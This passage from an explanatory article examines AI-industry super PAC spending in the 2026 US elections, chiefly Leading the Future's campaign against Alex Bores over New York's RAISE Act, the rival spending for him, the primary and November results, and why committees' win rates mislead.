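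Copying California's wording also reduced the patchwork of state rules, though the two states still set different deadlines for reporting incidents. New York may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict. The law applies to any covered model that operates in New York, so a Chinese company offering one there has the same duties as an American company. Developers may remove information from published documents to protect national security, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The claim about foreign manipulation is the hardest to connect with the law's text, which deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

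The network opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Yet all but about $120,000 of its spending against Bores came after Hochul had signed that version, so blocking the bill cannot explain most of the campaign. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, suggested a likelier motive in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He sees such spending as partly a signal to other politicians that the industry will target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without its input. Bores gave a similar explanation in financial terms, telling NOTUS in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for the donors, "because their returns could be trillions".

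### From AI to immigration

The first advertisement, in December 2025, was about AI. The network claimed in the ad that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on it.

In January 2026 Think Big shifted its attacks on Bores to his connection to Palantir, which supplies software to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It spent $326,000 on a television and digital advertisement claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations". Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and Bores and most of the other Democratic candidates wanted to abolish the agency. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) described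 tying a candidate to ICE as a potentially potent attack in such a Democratic district.

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that called the statements "false and defamatory", and also wrote to the television stations. It accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not withdraw the advertisement over the weekend. Vlasto responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and demanding that he disclose all his work and pay at Palantir. He said the RAISE Act was meant to appease "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", a label the network's nonprofit also used.

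City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) gives the most detailed account of his job there. Bores joined as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019. By then he was one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government. He said he never worked on the ICE contract and that his contracts were with agencies such as the Justice Department and Veterans Affairs. His spokesperson said he had refused a government request to add immigration work to the Justice Department contract. Bores said he quit because Palantir would not put the safeguards he recommended into its renewed agreement with ICE. Palantir renewed the agreement in August 2019, five months after he left.

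No public evidence contradicts him on the contract, so the advertisement's claim that he built technology for ICE is unsupported. There is more reason to doubt his account of leaving on principle, because people inside and outside Palantir had been objecting to the ICE work for about two years before he left, and he already had another job arranged. A voter could reasonably hold it against him that he stayed so long, though that is a weaker accusation than the one in the advertisement.

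The network was also poorly placed to make this criticism because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir and supports Trump. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican committee, and not to Think Big. The reported gift did go to American Mission, but the two committees share leaders and a parent that funds both. Other large donors to the network also supported Trump, whose deportations the advertisement condemned.

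### The money on each side

Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February 2026, when the first $450,000 supporting him arrived, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) records a total of $6.47 million in the race by 9 June. The payments it lists went to Lantern Production Consultants, one of the two Delaware companies in Campaign Legal Center's complaint.

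By then the groups supporting Bores were spending more. The largest share came from Public First, the rival network. Anthropic has given it money, though not for use in elections. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. A smaller committee, Dream NYC, also supported Bores because of his position on AI.

Published totals differ because they cover different groups and dates. The Verge (2026) used Transformer's counts for both sides. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave a figure only for Public First, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave one for Larsen's committee.

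| Spending | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | $8.15 million | Think Big only (The Verge) |
| For Bores, combined | $19.4 million | Two super PACs linked to Anthropic, plus Larsen's (The Verge) |
| For Bores, Public First | About $13 million | Public First's network only; part of the combined figure (NOTUS) |
| For Bores, You Can Push Back | Nearly $2 million | Spending reported by 22 June; Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million (Michigan Public, Newsday) |
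| For Bores, Dream NYC | $0.58 million | An early, incomplete count (Transformer) |
| For Micah Lasher | $10 million | A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor (NOTUS) |

The $27 million in Rogelberg's title combines spending by AI groups on both sides and excludes Bloomberg's money. That total is more than Bores's own campaign spent. Outside groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

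This gave his opponents a new argument. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President Kennedy, said at a debate that Bores was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Brad Carson of Public First objected to his group being called Anthropic's tool, and said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Bores said the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies. AI company employees did not split neatly by employer in their support for him. In an early count by Transformer, Anthropic employees had given his campaign $186,000, Google employees $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500.

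### The result

Micah Lasher, a state Assemblymember who once worked for Nadler, won the primary on 23 June 2026. With 94 per cent of ballot scanners reporting, he had 39.0 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35.0, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg had 10.8 per cent and George Conway, a lawyer and critic of Trump, had 6.1.

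Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher, who beat him, has similar views on AI. Lasher co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you".

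### Whether the attack hurt or helped him

NOTUS counted the result among the network's first victories in a competitive election. The simplest evidence is that Bores lost by four points after $8 million of advertising against him. Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (March 2026) also suggests that the message was reaching people. Of the 404 likely voters interviewed, 20 per cent had recently heard mostly negative things about Bores and 14 per cent mostly positive. Bores and Lasher had the same favourable rating, 37 per cent, but 17 per cent viewed Bores unfavourably, compared with 6 per cent for Lasher. But Schlossberg and Conway had higher unfavourable ratings, at 22 and 25 per cent, and the network had not campaigned against either.

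Others argue that the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noted that the network did not celebrate the loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework. Shortly before the vote, *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) argued that people had heard of Bores because of the campaign against him. In November, Bores had thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

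In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued that Fairshake's method had worked because few voters were paying attention to cryptocurrency. Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, Piper argued, so an attack by the AI industry can make voters favor its target. The network soon changed its subject from AI to immigration, which fits part of this explanation. But people can care about an issue without voting on it. Rogelberg cited research by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

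The polls below cannot show whether the attack raised Bores's support, because the earliest began more than two months after the first advertisement. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported a survey for Conway's campaign, and West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) gave that survey's figure for Schlossberg. Dream NYC's poll appeared in *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, and Emerson College's appeared in *The Race to Be the Face of Manhattan Is Extremely Tight* (2026).

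| Poll or count | Date (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, for Conway | 25 February to 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| Dream NYC, which supported Bores | Late February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Hart Research | 9 to 13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| Emerson College | May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| Primary, early count | 23 June | 35.0% | 39.0% | 10.8% | – |

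The first two polls were taken at almost the same time, but their figures for Bores's support differed by nine points, with each result favoring the poll's sponsor. City & State warned that the GQR survey probably measured mostly name recognition. From March to May, Bores's support hardly changed, while Lasher's grew. Between May and the primary, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher 17, so the undecided voters seem to have split almost evenly. These figures show no sign that the attacks made Bores's support collapse or won him a surge of sympathy.

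One result in the Hart survey supports the view that publicity helped Bores. Among voters who knew all four main candidates, he led Lasher by 38 per cent to 24. But such voters follow politics closely and may have liked him for other reasons. He was also a strong candidate before the attack, having raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign in October.

A third possibility is that the AI money made little difference to who won. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher was expected to beat Bores. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and Hochul and Bloomberg also supported him. Lasher was especially strong among older voters. AARP (2026) commissioned a Siena poll of likely voters aged 50 and over, in which he led by 32 per cent to 21. That age group made up 62 per cent of Hart's sample. Bores had advantages too, including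 the support of the state's AFL-CIO labour federation, as The Nation (2026) reported. Both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act, so voters who cared about AI safety did not have to choose Bores.

The result cannot show which reading is right, because groups spent money against Bores and for him at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advertisements against him lowered his share of the vote by six points and the spending for him raised it by six. He would have finished on 35 per cent, the same as if neither had any effect. The attack also prompted some of the spending for him. Larsen told the Associated Press that he joined in because of "OpenAI's threats" against candidates who favour regulation. A fair estimate of what Leading the Future achieved would have to weigh whatever damage the advertisements did against the help Bores got from that money and the free publicity,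 and nobody can observe how he would have done if the network had ignored him. An experiment that showed the advertisements to some voters and not to others could measure their direct effect, but not the effect of the donations and news coverage they provoked.

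## The other 2026 races and the November results

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races in 2026, by Citation Needed's count. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Bores and the rest supporting candidates.

### Spending by party

Sledge's figures for individual candidates cover the primaries. The network's general-election spending on each candidate is the whole-cycle total in FEC filings minus Sledge's figure.

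| Stage | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $9.1 million (14 candidates) | $10.2 million (21 candidates) | $8.2 million | $27.4 million |
| General election | $1.5 million | $8.6 million | – | About $10 million |
| Whole cycle | $10.6 million | $18.8 million | $8.2 million | $37.6 million |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Transformer's *Think Big*, a second count from FEC data, agrees on the Democratic side, with $10.6 million for 16 candidates by 1 December. Eleven of the 16 were already members of Congress.

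These figures support only part of the claim that the campaign was right-wing. In the primaries the network divided its support almost evenly, 47 per cent for Democrats and 53 per cent for Republicans. Primary money in a safe seat can't help one party against the other, because it affects only which Democrat or which Republican holds the seat. In the general election, where money can change which party wins a seat, the network gave 85 per cent to Republicans. More than half of that supported one senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina, but even without her the Republican share would have been about 70 per cent.

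Axios' *Scoop* reported that the network endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, Democrats who had all said that AI needs to be regulated. Vlasto described them as part of a coalition for a national framework. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, the Oklahoma Senate candidate. Transformer's *OK Senate* shows $808,000 in support from Public First's Republican committee and $474,000 from American Mission.

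### Primary races and their advertisements

Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran in a crowded Republican primary for an open House seat in Texas. American Mission's advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune, the ad came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober, nearly half of the advertising money on his side, and he won the nomination in March.

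Outside money is most likely to matter in a primary like this, where voters can't choose by party, many don't know the candidates, and the winner usually takes the seat in November. Nobody can tell whether Gober would have won without that money.

Think Big used the opposite message for Democrats. Its advertisement for Ben McAdams in Utah said voters could trust him because he "fought back against MAGA". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump according to the audience.

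In Illinois the network supported two former members of Congress who wanted to return. Jesse Jackson Jr. received $1.43 million, more than any other Democrat it backed, and lost the primary in the 2nd District. Transformer reported that Melissa Bean received $1.14 million and won in the 8th.

The network emphasised its victories. After the first primaries in March, it said it was "proud to back three successful candidates", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In April, after Jackson had lost, Fox News reported that the network was claiming success in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and quoted Moffatt on "our recent success across other primaries".

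### "Data Center Darline"

Darline Graham took over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. The state is normally safe for Republicans, but she supported data centres while many in her party were backing away from them. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers."

American Mission and Building the Future, the network's new pro-data-centre committee, spent $4.8 million on her. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the committee put all its $2.5 million into this race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the support, nicknaming her "Data Center Darline" and building a website under that name. Newsweek's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Government That Works PAC, a group supporting Democrats, ran an advertisement claiming that "data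 centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates level at 48 per cent. Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

The network's money gave Andrews material for her attack, so it may have lost Graham votes as well as won her some. The result can't show how many votes the nickname changed, because Andrews also campaigned on living costs, healthcare and ending a war, and Democrats did well across the country that night.

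### The retreat from contested races

After the New York primary in June, the network stopped paying to oppose candidates and spent much less. By 26 October it had put only $7.4 million into the general election while holding $34 million in cash, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article drawing on The Intercept's analysis. That analysis found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending over the whole election went to contested general election races.

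The 5 per cent figure depends on which races count as contested. Rouhandeh reported $4.5 million for Graham by late October, which is more than 5 per cent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in the cycle. The Intercept therefore probably classed South Carolina as safe, while Sataua put it among the most competitive races.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". By his account, the groups stayed out of close races because they had learned that voters disliked their industry and that visible support could hurt a candidate. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest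 donors.

The network may instead have been building relationships with candidates who were going to win anyway. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups spend on candidates who already agree with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Rogelberg that AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win. A group that wants friends in Congress has little reason to pay for a close race if it can support a likely winner for much less.

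The timing favours this second explanation, because the network was backing likely winners well before June. In April it announced $1.5 million for candidates in three reliably Republican House seats. The New York race also makes the change look larger than it was. Without the money against Bores, the network's spending fell from about $19 million in the primaries to $10 million in the general election.

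Fear of voters better explains why the network stopped attacking candidates and left so much money unspent. But a group trying to avoid attention probably would not have created a pro-data-centre committee late in the campaign and spent all of that committee's money on one senator, Graham. Rouhandeh thought the industry was desperate to keep its allies, which explains this spending better than either general explanation.

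### The results on 3 November

Democrats won control of Congress. The table gives results from Sataua's report for some of the closest races the two networks entered. The sums include primary spending, and the percentages for Flint and Buckhout are from the count when they conceded.

| Candidate | Race | Backed by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
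| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 to $310,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3–43.7 |

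The results in the table support a more modest claim than Public First's statement, reported by Stan, that the election was "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future lost three of its four races in the table, but it won the one in which the two networks backed opposing candidates, although Public First had spent about three times as much. Party predicts the results better than either network's support does. Five of the six candidates' results fit a good night for Democrats, and the exception, Ricketts, was running against an independent.

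Public First's side could also claim a win in Ohio. Groups that want tighter AI rules had spent more against the Republican senator Jon Husted than against anyone else, by Rouhandeh's count, and he lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate.

### Why a win rate says little

Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, wrote after the election that the crypto and AI committees had mostly backed losers in the races where their money could make a difference, "though you wouldn't know it from what the industries are saying". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), she objected in particular to how crypto's Fairshake counted its victories.

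Suppose a hypothetical committee gives $100,000 to each of 18 candidates in safe seats and $4 million to each of two candidates in close races. If the 18 win and the other two lose, the committee can announce a 90 per cent win rate, even though only 18 per cent of its money went to winners and its candidates lost both races that its spending might have changed.

In *Election results*, White sorts races by forecasters' ratings before counting wins. Races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" count as competitive. For races rated "Likely" or "Solid" for one party, White records whether the money backed the favourite or the underdog. Fairshake's spokesman had claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers.

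By the same calculation, about 5 per cent of the money Leading the Future spent on the four close races in the table went to Moskowitz, its only winner in those races.

Primaries need a separate count because in a safe seat the primary often decides who wins. Gober's nomination was a success for the network even if the November election was a formality. By White's count, crypto and AI committees together got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91 per cent), but only 72 per cent of their money was spent on the winning side.

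Ratings can also change during a campaign, and a race that looks safe in spring can be competitive by November. In March, Axios described the North Carolina seat Buckhout was contesting as red and her election as all but guaranteed. Flint's Montana seat was one of the three "reliably Republican" seats in April, but both candidates lost.

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan. That was down from $34 million, and advertising after 26 October accounts for only about $3 million of the drop. A super PAC can keep unspent money for later elections. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry they expect to spend again, and may be afraid of angering it. White argued that Fairshake's influence also comes from fear, and that its losses have weakened it.

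### What voters think about AI

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, which Rogelberg cited, 57 per cent of voters said its risks outweigh its benefits. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75 per cent had fears or concerns about its growth. Despite this concern, AI is a low priority for voters, and it ranked 29th among 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey.

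Koltai noted that distrust of AI crosses party lines, but politicians are more divided by party. When Newsweek scored members of Congress on their views of data centres, from one (sceptic) to five (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Republican who supports data centres therefore risks disagreeing with many Republican voters, and Andrews took advantage of that in South Carolina.

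Voters' opposition to data centres is clearer than their views on laws like the RAISE Act. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their community, and on 3 November voters sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, TIME, 2026) says this anger helped Democrats win.

But none of these results measures support for safety rules on advanced AI. A town can refuse a data centre without changing what a developer must report about its models. NBC's question comes closer, but the risks people had in mind could include lost jobs or fraud as well as catastrophes. Measuring support for safety rules would require asking about particular duties, such as independent tests before a model's release, and what people would give up for them. Husted's record shows how a politician can respond to one concern without addressing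 the other. As Ohio's lieutenant governor he had welcomed data centres, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. A voter could want lower electricity costs while having no opinion on how developers test their models.
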